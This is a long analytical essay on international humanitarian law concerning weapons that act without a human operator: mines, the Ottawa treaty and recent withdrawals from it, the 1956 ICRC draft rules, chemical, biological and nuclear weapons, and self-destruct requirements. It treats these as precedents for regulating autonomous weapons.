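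Iran also had a separate duty to notify shipping. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis 2026) reports that Tehran has claimed that it alone knows where the mines are. If so, Iran could have published their positions and chose not to; otherwise, it lost control of its mines in the sense the delegates of 1907 had in mind. Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that ships "could collide with sea mines" and published charts of narrow corridors through Iranian waters, where Iran planned to charge ships a $2 million toll, but a general threat does not give notice of danger zones. Iran might argue that military needs excused the delay, though that excuse weakens each month.

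The case against Iran rests more safely on customary law than on the Convention, which Just Security applies directly. Under Article 7, the Convention does not apply if the United States, Iran or Israel is not a party. The United States ratified it. Persia, as Iran then was, signed it, but a signature does not make a state a party, and Israel did not exist at the time. Just Security's earlier article also mistakenly claims that Hague VIII explicitly forbids using mines to deny passage through international straits. The treaty does not mention straits, and that prohibition comes from the law of the sea and the naval manuals.

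### What the Mine Ban Treaty covers

By the mid-1990s most governments accepted that landmines were a humanitarian disaster, but talks in the CCW, which needed consensus, had produced only modest limits. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that 122 countries did so on 3 and 4 December 1997. The parties promise to observe the ban "under any circumstances", including war. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten.

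The scope of the 1997 treaty's ban depends on its definition of an antipersonnel mine. Article 2, as quoted in a guide to landmines by FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, defines it as a mine that can disable, wound or kill people and is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 had said "primarily designed". Campaigners objected that a manufacturer could claim some other primary purpose for a mine that killed pedestrians, and the negotiators of the 1997 treaty dropped "primarily".

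The treaty has no clause exempting command-detonated mines. No such clause is necessary, because a mine fired by an operator is not exploded by the victim's presence and so falls outside the definition. One state party, quoted by Human Rights Watch, explained the difference by describing a soldier who "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation".

The best-known example is the American Claymore, a curved plastic case that stands above the ground on short legs and, when it explodes, throws about 700 steel balls forward in a fan. A soldier can fire it by squeezing a hand-held device at the end of a wire, or can rig it to a tripwire and leave. The treaty allows only the first use. This distinction does not quite fit the treaty's word "designed", because a factory makes the same Claymore for both purposes. So although the treaty bans a type of weapon, for the Claymore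 it works in practice as a rule about how soldiers use it. States parties keep their Claymores and promise to fire them only by command, and campaigners have urged them to alter the mines so that they cannot be fitted with a tripwire.

### The quarrel over anti-handling devices

An anti-handling device protects a mine from people who try to remove it. It might be a second fuse beneath an anti-vehicle mine that fires when somebody lifts the mine. The person lifting it is then the victim, so on a plain reading the mine would also count as antipersonnel. Article 2 prevents this by providing that a mine designed for vehicles does not count as antipersonnel merely because it has an anti-handling device. It defines such a device as one that activates when somebody tampers with the mine or otherwise intentionally disturbs it.

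States parties have never agreed on whether the treaty covers anti-vehicle mines so sensitive that a person can set them off by accident. A deminer who digs up a mine disturbs it intentionally, but a child who trips over it or a farmer who brushes against its tilt rod (a thin upright stick that fires some anti-vehicle mines when it bends) does so by accident. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the Red Cross and many states parties hold that a mine which goes off in such accidents is an antipersonnel mine, whatever its label. Britain and some others hold that a mine designed for vehicles stays outside the treaty even if a person can accidentally set it off.

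The campaigners' reading fits the treaty's purpose better, because the harm to a child is the same whatever the device was designed to do. The British reading is closer to the word "designed". Oddly, the campaigners' reading makes the answer depend on the victim's state of mind, since it accepts a device that kills only people who meant to disturb the mine. Neither reading considers the role of an operator.

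### Does the operator make the legal difference?

The treaty bans a Claymore set off by a tripwire but not one fired by a soldier, even though the explosive, the steel balls and the arc of fire are the same. Human Rights Watch infers that human control was "a key factor" in deciding which mines to ban, and that states have objected to weapons that can kill without it.

Replacing a Claymore's tripwire with a soldier who fires it changes two things. A person now chooses the moment of the explosion, and the weapon stops threatening passers-by once the soldier leaves, whereas a tripwire can go on working for years after the battle. The states that negotiated the treaty may have valued the soldier's judgement, or they may only have wanted no minefields left behind, and we cannot tell which from the Claymore alone. The treaty also bans antipersonnel mines that destroy themselves after a set time,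 which suggests that the states did not object only to how long mines last. A later section covers such built-in limits.

The treaty also requires little of the operator. A soldier who fires a Claymore at a noise in the dark may break the general rules on targeting, but does not break the Mine Ban Treaty. The definition ensures that a person controls when the weapon fires and so has the chance to judge whether the target may be attacked at that moment, but it does not require the person to make that judgment.

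Anti-vehicle mines are the most serious difficulty for the inference. They have no operator either, and a bus full of passengers sets one off as readily as an armoured car. Yet the treaty does not cover them, as Delval and Rogers (2025) note in *Legality and Reality*, their brief on the withdrawals. If the absence of an operator had been enough to condemn a weapon, the states that met in Ottawa would have had to ban these mines as well.

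| Weapon | What sets it off | Treaty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine | A ship | Hague VIII: must become harmless within an hour after its layer loses control |
| Anchored contact mine | A ship | Hague VIII: must become harmless if it breaks loose |
| Antipersonnel landmine | A person | Mine Ban Treaty: complete ban |
| Claymore with a tripwire | A person | Mine Ban Treaty: complete ban |
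| Claymore on command | An operator | Outside the Mine Ban Treaty |
| Anti-vehicle mine | A vehicle | Outside the Mine Ban Treaty |

Anti-vehicle mines endanger fewer civilians than anti-personnel mines because pedestrians don't set them off, and in a country with few cars the difference may be big. A supporter of the inference can point this out, but would then have to accept that the ban depended on who was likely to get hurt as well as on the missing operator. Military value probably counted too, since armies care more about stopping tanks than about stopping infantry, and a treaty that covered both kinds of mine would have attracted fewer signatures. Several governments later tried to agree on tighter rules for anti-vehicle mines in the CCW, and gave up in 2006.

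The table supports a limited version of the inference, that the absence of an operator was necessary for the 1997 treaty's ban but not sufficient. Every mine that the treaty bans lacks an operator, but so do many mines that are still lawful.

### The reasons in the treaty itself

The preamble of the Mine Ban Treaty begins with the suffering of people whom mines kill or maim, "mostly innocent and defenceless civilians and especially children". It then describes how mines obstruct reconstruction and the return of refugees, and their effects "for years after emplacement". It also invokes the principles that armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants and must not cause unnecessary suffering, but it does not mention control, operators or triggers.

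Recent figures show that mines still cause the kind of harm the preamble describes. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the British demining charity MAG, reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, a tenth more than the year before, and that about 84 per cent were civilians. These totals include victims of unexploded shells and bombs, so they overstate the harm caused by mines alone. In June 2026 the UN human rights office counted at least 58 contaminated states and territories. Some of the mines there date to the world wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

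None of this refutes Human Rights Watch. Mines kill civilians years after a war largely because nobody is there to hold fire, so the lack of human control partly explains the suffering. But the preamble's case for a ban rests on that suffering, so it would offer little ground for banning a victim-activated weapon that harmed very few civilians. An objection to the missing human decision would be as strong as before. A later section discusses other explanations of the ban, such as the limited military value of antipersonnel mines.

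### Five neighbours of Russia leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland declared that they "unanimously recommend withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention", in the words of the joint statement that Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty* carried. Finland followed in April. Under the treaty a state must give six months' notice, and its withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. Human Rights Watch (2025) lists when each government submitted its notice:

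| State | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

They were the first states to leave. With Lebanon's recent accession, the treaty has 162 parties, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

The five governments pointed to the danger from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. According to Stohl, a director at the Stimson Center in Washington who criticised their case, they wanted every tool available to deter or fight a Russian invasion. Mines appeal to a state with a long land border and a small army because they slow attackers, hold them under fire and need few soldiers. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce new mines, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*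 (Abramson, 2026).

The remaining parties met in Geneva in December 2025. Some delegations acknowledged the security worries of the five withdrawing states. Others insisted that the weapon is indiscriminate and that its military value could not outweigh the human harm. The final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too mild.

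### Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine is a party to the treaty and cannot withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Its foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift, argues that Russia's mass use of antipersonnel mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The states parties rejected the move in Geneva, affirming that the treaty does not allow suspension, and Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign against landmines, calls it unlawful. They are right on the text, though Ukraine's complaint about Russia's advantage is real. A promise that holds "under any circumstances" and a clause that delays withdrawal until a war is over would both be pointless if a party could suspend its duties in wartime.

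There were signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones had apparently delivered, according to UN News (2025).

The United States has never joined the Ottawa Convention, and its policy on antipersonnel mines has changed with its presidents. In June 2022 the Biden administration pledged not to develop, produce or acquire them, and confined their use to the Korean peninsula. In late 2024 it made an exception to its ban on transfers and sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine twice in twelve days, according to the Stimson Center.

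On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the Pentagon's rules implementing the Biden policy. In a memorandum issued under the name of the Department of War, he ordered a review and a recommendation for a new policy within 90 days. He called for an approach that would meet operational needs "while still limiting the risk of harm to non-combatants". His aims included ending geographic limits. Commanders would decide where and when to lay "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a time. *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, quotes the memorandum as calling mines a "force multiplier". By March 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) had listed the change among several Pentagon decisions that it said had weakened the protection of civilians.

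### What is left of the precedent

The powers that rejected the balloon ban in 1907 did so after airships had become steerable. Antipersonnel mines have undergone no comparable change, and the five governments that left did not claim otherwise. They are prepared to use a weapon whose victims they cannot choose because they think a weaker defence against Russia would be worse. The American position is different, since a mine that expires does address the problem of persistence, though it gives its user no control over when it detonates while it is live.

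The withdrawals therefore do not answer the argument about control, but they show how much weight governments give it when they feel threatened. For most of the treaty's history, the states that refused to join were large military powers and countries with a hostile neighbour, such as South Korea. The five had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed remote, and Finland and Poland had waited until 2012. They seem to have always regarded the ban more as a restriction they could accept at little risk than as an obligation.

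This weakens the mine ban as evidence that states think a weapon without human control is wrong in itself. If they thought so, an enemy's use of such weapons would not change their minds, just as an enemy's shooting of prisoners would not justify doing the same. It also makes it harder to claim that customary law forbids antipersonnel mines everywhere, because five of the states most likely to fight have now declined to treat the ban as binding.

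The damage is limited because only five of the 167 parties have left the Ottawa Convention. Those five are still bound by the general rules against indiscriminate attacks and by the CCW's amended mines protocol, which requires them to record where they lay mines and to protect civilians from them. A Finnish officer who scatters antipersonnel mines across a road that refugees are using would still be acting unlawfully. But Finland is no longer bound by a treaty that bans these mines however they are used.

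## Weapons whose effects cannot be contained or called back

Gas, disease and radioactive fallout spread from where they are released, whereas a landmine, which may remain dangerous for decades, threatens only people near it. Even a person who carefully chooses the target and moment of release cannot control who else is harmed.

Some weapons cannot be called back, but their effects can still be contained. A gunner cannot recall an artillery shell after firing it, but knows roughly how far the fragments will fly, and they all land within seconds. Someone who releases a pathogen cannot predict how many people will fall ill, or where, and has no way to stop it. Doctors can slow an epidemic with vaccines and quarantine, but most of those doctors will be working for the side that was attacked.

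Being able to call a weapon back matters most when its effects are hard to contain. If a shell turns out to be heading for a school and the gunner cannot stop it, the result is a disaster for that school but the damage ends there, whereas a cloud of germs heading for a city may cause damage for months. A way of stopping a weapon can therefore partly make up for being unable to predict where it will go.

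### The Red Cross rules of 1956

The clearest statement of the principle is in Chapter IV of the ICRC's *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1956), which never became law. The chapter is titled "Weapons with uncontrollable effects" and contains two articles. The ICRC drew up the rules with the help of experts after the governing board of the league of national Red Cross societies asked it in 1954 for a text that would protect civilians from "atomic, chemical and bacteriological warfare".

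Article 14 prohibited weapons whose harm "could spread to an unforeseen degree" or escape their users' control "either in space or in time", and so endanger civilians. It mentioned incendiary, chemical, bacteriological and radioactive agents in particular, but the words "or other agents" left the list open. The word "could" set a low threshold, since an objector would have had to show only that a gas might drift into the next town. The reference to time covered weapons that remain dangerous after the battle, such as a chemical that contaminates the soil.

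A second paragraph extended the ban to delayed-action weapons whose dangerous effects were liable to reach civilians. A time bomb may land where the aircrew aimed it and explode at the hour they set, and its effects are reasonably contained because its blast is no bigger than that of any other bomb. But the crew cannot recall it, and nobody can stop the timer from a distance if a family moves back into the house next door before it explodes.

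Article 15 would have required weapons capable of seriously harming civilians to have, "so far as possible", a safety device that made them harmless when they escaped from their users' control. This would have extended a similar duty that the Hague Convention of 1907 imposed on navies that laid drifting mines. Article 15 would also have required armies to chart their minefields and hand over the charts when the fighting ended.

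Article 14 prohibited weapons that might escape control, yet the drafters assumed in Article 15 that some lawful weapons would do so. The most sensible reading is that a safety device could make a weapon lawful under Article 14. A mine that disarms itself stops endangering civilians, but no such device can be fitted to a germ. However, Article 15 also regulated ordinary minefields, which have no safety device and may kill civilians years after an army lays them. The drafters evidently did not think that the ban on delayed-action weapons covered these minefields, although its wording could include them.

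The ICRC's vice-president, Siordet, presented the rules to a Red Cross conference in New Delhi in October 1957. According to the ICRC's *Final Record Concerning the Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1958), he explained that a ban on nuclear weapons alone would leave out all the other devices that can kill civilians in large numbers, and that the Red Cross had no competence "in the art of war and still less in nuclear science". He therefore wanted principles that would hold for any weapon, "whether it is already known or yet to be invented". Article 14 is attractive as a precedent for autonomous weapons because it depended on what the user could control, so a new technology would not have needed a new treaty.

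### The quarrel in New Delhi

Sixty-two delegates from forty-seven countries spoke about the rules, and much of the debate concerned Article 14. Everybody understood that the article had implications for the atomic bomb, though it did not mention the bomb.

The Communist delegations wanted the draft rules to mention nuclear weapons. Čech of Czechoslovakia argued that nuclear tests "have already escaped from the control of those making them", and he took this as proof that nobody could control the effects in war. His delegation proposed to prohibit nuclear, bacteriological and chemical weapons by name and to keep the formula about control for all other weapons. Mesaros of the Romanian Red Cross complained of "vague wording" and pointed out that a 1955 draft had been more categorical. Her amendment dropped the control criterion and covered any weapon "whose destructive effects endanger the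 civilian population", which, read literally, would include almost every weapon. Kunz (1959), in *The 1956 Draft Rules of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, lists nine Communist delegations that took this side, along with Burma and Syria.

The Americans thought the text already went too far. General Gruenther of the American Red Cross observed that Articles 8, 9 and 10, on precautions in attack and the bombing of whole areas, would together with Article 14 virtually prohibit the use of atomic weapons. He did not think the Red Cross should choose between governments that wanted an unconditional ban and those that would accept one only as part of general disarmament. Colonel Draper, speaking for the British government, found legal defects in the rules and warned that forcing law onto questions that deeply divide states "tends to undo achievements in the international legal order".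 The Philippines wanted to preserve a right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence, and Peru wanted to delete Article 14.

Some delegates who supported the article disagreed about its meaning, or at least left it unclear. Brazil's delegate argued that it already covered all indiscriminate warfare and did not need to name the bomb. Indonesia accepted the rules unaltered, on the understanding that in connection with Article 14 "the use of atomic weapons is not excluded". The speaker probably meant that the prohibition included atomic weapons, but the phrase could also mean that armies could still use them.

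General Schepers of the Netherlands Red Cross had the more practical worry that commanders would ignore rules that paid too little attention to the requirements of war. He thought such rules would be "one more scrap of paper" and might even weaken respect for the rules that armies did follow.

The conference avoided a decision and unanimously asked the ICRC to send governments the rules, the debates and the proposed amendments. There was "virtually no reaction", according to the ICRC's introductory note to the rules. In its 1969 report to a later Red Cross conference, *Reaffirmation and Development of the Laws and Customs Applicable in Armed Conflicts*, the ICRC still complained that governments had taken no real action for a long time.

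Hardly anyone in New Delhi defended weapons that escape their users' control. The delegates disagreed about whether a general rule should settle the status of nuclear weapons, and the Western governments that owned them did not want it settled by implication. The Soviet Union owned them too, but an unconditional ban would have weakened it less, because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. A broad rule about control gives every government a reason to check whether the rule covers its own weapons, so supporters of a general standard of human control face the same difficulty today.

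### What reached the Protocol of 1977

Much of the 1956 draft did eventually become law, and the ICRC points out that many of its provisions resemble those of the 1977 Protocols. Article 9 of the draft required those carrying out an attack to break it off if they saw that it would harm civilians more than the rules allowed. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I contains a similar duty to cancel or suspend an attack. This duty depends on the attacker still being able to stop, so it is of little use to civilians once someone has released a weapon that cannot be called back.

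Article 14 of the draft survived in a weaker form in Article 51(4)(c) of the Protocol, the rule against weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The draft had covered weapons whose effects *could* escape control. For example, a gas might stay over the enemy's trenches on nine days out of ten and drift into a village on the tenth. Article 14 would have prohibited it outright. Under the Protocol, a state that owned the gas could argue that weather forecasts allow it to limit the effects, and that the legality of each attack should depend on that day's wind. The Protocol also left out the list of agents, the ban on delayed-action weapons and the general duty to fit safety devices.

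Nuclear weapons again account for much of the caution. When the ICRC submitted its drafts for the Protocols, it said it did not intend to address atomic, bacteriological or chemical warfare, which governments were dealing with elsewhere. Bugnion (2018), in *Adoption of the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, names the legality of nuclear weapons and the status of wars of national liberation as the two questions that might have wrecked the negotiations. The United States signed on the understanding that the Protocol's new rules did not regulate nuclear weapons, and Britain and France took the same position.

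The ICRC now applies the rule on effects to autonomous weapons. Its position paper, ICRC (2026), singles out systems whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what such a system will do, they have "a lack of control over their effects", which may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature. This is close to the draft's rule on effects that spread "to an unforeseen degree", but it stretches the word "effects". In 1956 the word referred mainly to fire, poison, germs and radiation spreading outwards from where the weapon landed. When an autonomous weapon attacks a bus instead of a tank, the failure is one of aim, and the damage may go no further than the bus.

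### How gas and germs travel

People who use gas or germs choose the place and moment of release, but much of what follows depends on the weather. At Loos in September 1915, British troops released chlorine that in places blew back into their own trenches. A cloud stays low and dense on a cool, still night because the air near the ground hardly mixes, while rising air on a sunny afternoon can break it up quickly. Rain washes some agents out of the air, and sunlight kills many bacteria. A poison or microbe that enters a river or reservoir spreads wherever the water flows.

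Contagious agents also multiply. Gas thins out from the point of release, whereas an infection can begin with a few people and grow. If ten people catch a disease and each patient infects two others, the tenth round of infection produces about 10,000 new cases (10 × 2¹⁰). For smallpox, with roughly two weeks between rounds, that would take about five months. If each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, the outbreak dies out. The average depends on how closely people live together, how many are immune and how quickly the authorities react, none of which an attacker controls.

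Many military biological agents do not spread from person to person, but they can still escape control. Anthrax, for example, hardly ever passes between people, but in 1979 spores that leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people downwind, and livestock in villages up to fifty kilometres away. The spores can also survive in soil for decades. Britain tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and 1943, and the authorities did not declare the island safe until 1990, after workers had soaked the ground with formaldehyde.

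Chemical agents are more varied. Tear gas clears within minutes in the open air, sarin usually evaporates within hours or days, and mustard gas can contaminate the ground for weeks. Someone who knows the wind and the terrain can reasonably estimate where a small quantity of a chemical agent will go, but nobody could make such an estimate for smallpox.

### "Uncontrollable and unpredictable"

In July 1969 the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, published a report by fourteen experts on chemical and biological weapons. They estimated the area one bomber could attack if the people below had no protection. A one-megaton nuclear bomb might affect up to 300 square kilometres, fifteen tons of nerve agent up to 60, and ten tons of a biological agent up to 100,000, about the size of Iceland. The biological figure in particular depended on favourable weather.

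Human Rights Watch quotes the report as calling controllability "a most important consideration" in the use of such agents as weapons, and treats this as evidence of a humanitarian concern. The quotation does not by itself establish that, because controllability also matters for military reasons. A commander planning an advance needs to know whether a cloud will stop before it reaches his own troops.

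The General Assembly was more explicit in resolution 2603, which it adopted on 16 December 1969 by 80 votes to three, with 36 abstentions. The resolution declared the use of chemical and biological agents in international armed conflicts contrary to generally recognised rules of international law. It called these methods of warfare inherently reprehensible because their effects "are often uncontrollable and unpredictable" and may injure combatants and non-combatants alike. The resolution supports Human Rights Watch's argument more directly than any other text on these weapons.

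The resolution also gave a reason that the memorandum does not quote: the serious risk that any use would lead to escalation. That reason would apply even to a perfectly contained attack. The word "often" is also a problem for the argument, because it implies that users can sometimes control the effects, yet the resolution makes no exception for those cases.

The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against the resolution. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the resolution covered any chemical used in war for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The disagreement was therefore partly about chemicals whose effects were milder or, in the case of tear gas, fairly short-lived. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so this one is better evidence of eighty governments' views than of the law at the time.

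President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons on 25 November. He promised that the United States would not use them even in retaliation and would dispose of its stocks. He cited their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including the possibility of global epidemics. He promised only that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first.

This difference is some evidence that control mattered, because gas is easier to contain than an epidemic. But gas was also more useful to an army, largely for that reason, so a president who cared only about military value might have drawn the same line. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, poisons that living things produce. Toxins do not multiply or pass from one victim to the next, and a cloud of toxin behaves much like a cloud of nerve agent. If containment had been his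 only concern, he could have kept toxins in the same category as nerve gas.

A US Army Reserve officer made the argument about control before Nixon did. In a 1964 piece cited by Human Rights Watch, the officer, writing in a personal capacity, said that biological warfare must be rejected as immoral when it "escapes completely from human control". This objection does not cover biological attacks that remain under control. A US Air Force manual from about fifty years later makes no such exception and groups biological and chemical weapons with those "incapable of being controlled".

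### The reasons in the two conventions

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but it allowed states to keep stocks, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbade its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological and toxin weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did the same for chemical weapons, banned their use "under any circumstances" and set up a system of inspections.

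The preambles to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention do not mention effects that escape the user's control. In the 1972 preamble, the parties declare that they are determined to exclude completely the possibility of biological agents and toxins being used as weapons, and convinced that such use would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The 1993 preamble expresses the same determination about chemical weapons and adds that the achievements of chemistry should be used exclusively for the benefit of mankind. Both preambles contain the phrase "strict and effective international control", but "control" there means the supervision of disarmament.

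Given this omission, the evidence for control as a motive comes from the resolution, the UN report and Nixon's statement, all from 1969. The omission does not prove that control was irrelevant, since diplomats write preambles to attract signatures, and a weapon may be repugnant partly because nobody can say where its effects will end. Human Rights Watch's cautious "in part" is about as much as the 1969 evidence supports.

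### Uses that stay contained

Both conventions also cover attacks whose effects hardly spread. In 1978 an assassin in London killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov by firing a tiny pellet, which probably contained ricin, into his leg. The poison harmed nobody else. Yet the 1972 convention forbids states to keep ricin for such a purpose, and the 1993 convention now forbids them to use it as a weapon on even one person.

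| Use | Can the user contain the effects? | Position under the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in a city | No | Prohibited |
| Anthrax spores over an airfield | Only in part, because they drift and persist | Prohibited |
| A ricin pellet in one man's leg | Yes | Prohibited |
| Tear gas in battle | Largely, because it soon clears | Prohibited |
| Tear gas at a riot | Largely, because it soon clears | Permitted for police |

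Even if control was the main reason for the bans, the difficulty of enforcement could explain why they cover the ricin pellet. A laboratory that can make enough toxin for one murder can make more, and inspectors cannot tell from a flask how its owner intends to use it. A treaty that prohibited only uncontrolled uses would be almost impossible to enforce, so even a government that worried solely about epidemics and drifting clouds would have reason to prohibit all uses. Users may also overestimate how well they can contain a poison. In 2018 attackers smeared a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury. He survived, but four months later Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to him, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent.

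The ban on tear gas in war is harder to explain in this way. The 1993 convention lets police use it on a crowd but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare, although the gas drifts the same way in both cases. The usual justification is the risk of escalation, since troops who see a cloud coming cannot tell what is in it and may reply with something worse.

The prohibition of poison is also much older than worries about gas clouds and epidemics. The Hague rules on land warfare of 1899 and 1907 forbade "poison or poisoned weapons", which would include a poisoned bayonet, even though a bayonet gives its user as much control over aim, timing and effects as any weapon can. People seem to have objected to poison because it was treacherous and gave its victims no chance to defend themselves, and some of that objection probably carried over to gas.

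States have never banned incendiary weapons as a class, even though incendiary bombs can start fires that spread through a city beyond anyone's control, and Article 14 lists incendiary agents first. A 1980 protocol to the CCW instead restricts where and how armies may use them, with the tightest limits on dropping them from aircraft near civilians.

Uncontrollable effects therefore explain the ban on contagious agents well, the ban on nerve gas less well, and the bans on toxins and tear gas very little. The ban on contagious agents is the most useful precedent for an argument about autonomous weapons, but these agents are also the least similar to such weapons, since a robot does not multiply and will eventually run out of fuel or ammunition.

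### Nuclear weapons at the International Court of Justice

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court found in its July 1996 opinion that the weapons' destructive power "cannot be contained in either space or time", a phrase Kellenberger (2010) quotes in *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*, a speech he gave as president of the ICRC. The Court also found that radiation would affect health, farming and natural resources over a very wide area and endanger future generations. The Red Cross had used almost the same words about space and time in Article 14, forty years earlier.

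Hiroshima and Nagasaki show how the effects of nuclear weapons can extend over time. According to Kellenberger, the number of deaths in the two cities grew two- to three-fold over the following five years. Whether an attacker can recall a nuclear weapon depends on how it is delivered. A government can order a bomber to turn round until the crew release the bomb, but it cannot call back a ballistic missile after launch, or the fallout from either weapon.

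The Court concluded that the use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to humanitarian law. It could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these conclusions, and the president's casting vote carried them. Three of the seven who voted against them did so because they thought every use would be unlawful.

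The Court's conclusion is hard to reconcile with its finding that the weapons' effects cannot be contained in space or time. If nobody can contain those effects, every use breaks the rule against effects that cannot be limited, and a state's desperation should make no difference, because humanitarian law binds both sides however just or urgent their cause. Kellenberger came close to this view when he said that, in light of the Court's finding, the ICRC found it "difficult to envisage" how any use could be compatible with the law.

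The judges may have thought the finding was true of nuclear weapons in general but not necessarily of every one. Britain had argued that a state could use a small warhead against warships on the high seas, or troops in a thinly populated area, with comparatively few civilian casualties. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American advocacy group, writes in *The Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* that the nuclear states had not shown that even "clean", low-yield weapons could comply with the law. That is a generous reading. The Court did observe that these states had not specified the circumstances that would justify such an attack or shown that it would not escalate. It also thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law's requirements, but said it lacked the basis for a definite ruling on limited use.

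The ICRC had been similarly cautious before the ruling. Sandoz, an ICRC director, wrote to the Court's president that nuclear weapons appeared at first sight to be incompatible with the ban on weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". He added that if the Court did not consider every use illegal, somebody would have to examine whether specific types might be lawful in well-defined situations. His choice of rule is surprising, because a modern missile can land very close to its target, and the rule on weapons' effects would have supported his argument better.

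States that wanted a clearer answer negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its preamble describes consequences that "transcend national borders" and that nobody could adequately address, and mentions the danger of a detonation by accident or miscalculation. The preamble also says that any use would violate the law of armed conflict, which the Court had declined to say. The treaty makes no exception for small warheads or for ships on the high seas.

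No state that has nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Almost every state, including most of those with nuclear weapons, has accepted the bans on biological and chemical weapons, yet some chemical weapons are far easier to contain than a nuclear explosion. Governments have given up weapons with uncontrollable effects much more readily when they did not think their survival depended on those weapons.

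## Built-in limits accepted in place of a human operator

Some treaties permit a weapon that its users have left behind if a built-in device limits the harm. The Hague Convention of 1907 let navies release drifting mines that became harmless within an hour, and the Red Cross's Draft Rules of 1956 would have required safety devices on a wider range of weapons. Two treaties now in force specify in more detail what such a device must do. The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 relies mainly on timers and batteries, while the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also relies on sensors that detect a target.

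### How a mine can disarm itself

States strengthened the CCW's mine rules in 1996 because mines were killing and injuring more people. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) contains the new rules, known as Amended Protocol II. The ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004), a printed edition of the treaty, describes them as "widely regarded as the minimum norms". The United Nations counts 107 parties to the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, which have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

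The protocol defines three kinds of device:

- A self-destruction mechanism automatically blows up the mine, usually when a timer runs out.
- A self-neutralisation mechanism makes the mine inoperable without destroying it, for example by moving the detonator away from the main charge.
- Self-deactivation happens when something the mine needs in order to fire, such as a battery, runs out for good.

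Self-deactivation is the most dependable of these limits because the mine can no longer fire once its battery runs out, and no part has to work for that to happen. A self-destruct timer, by contrast, leaves the mine live if it breaks. Self-deactivation helps only if the mine needs electricity to fire, which an old pressure mine with a spring-driven striker does not. The explosive also stays in the ground, and a deminer who finds the mine has to treat it as live.

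The strictest rules apply to remotely delivered mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Remotely delivered antipersonnel mines must have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that deactivates them. The force laying the mines must record the estimated area, the number and type of mines and the time of laying, and must warn civilians "unless circumstances do not permit". Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need such devices only "to the extent feasible", with no required success rate, and anti-vehicle mines laid by hand need none.

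The original 1980 protocol listed a remote-controlled switch as one acceptable way to disarm scattered mines, but the 1996 rules for antipersonnel mines require automatic devices instead. A switch lets the user disarm the mines only while someone is still there to operate it, and armies that retreat or collapse tend to leave their mines behind.

### What the rules allow for 10,000 mines

The protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the back-up included, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. For an army that scatters 10,000 antipersonnel mines, the limits are as follows:

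| Time since laying | Mines not destroyed, at most | Mines still working, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 30 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Day 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 120 | 1,000 | 10 |

The back-up must disable 99 out of every 100 mines that failed to blow up, to reduce the number of working mines from 1,000 to 10. The 990 disabled mines remain in the field. A farmer who finds a mine cannot tell whether it still works, so somebody has to clear the whole field.

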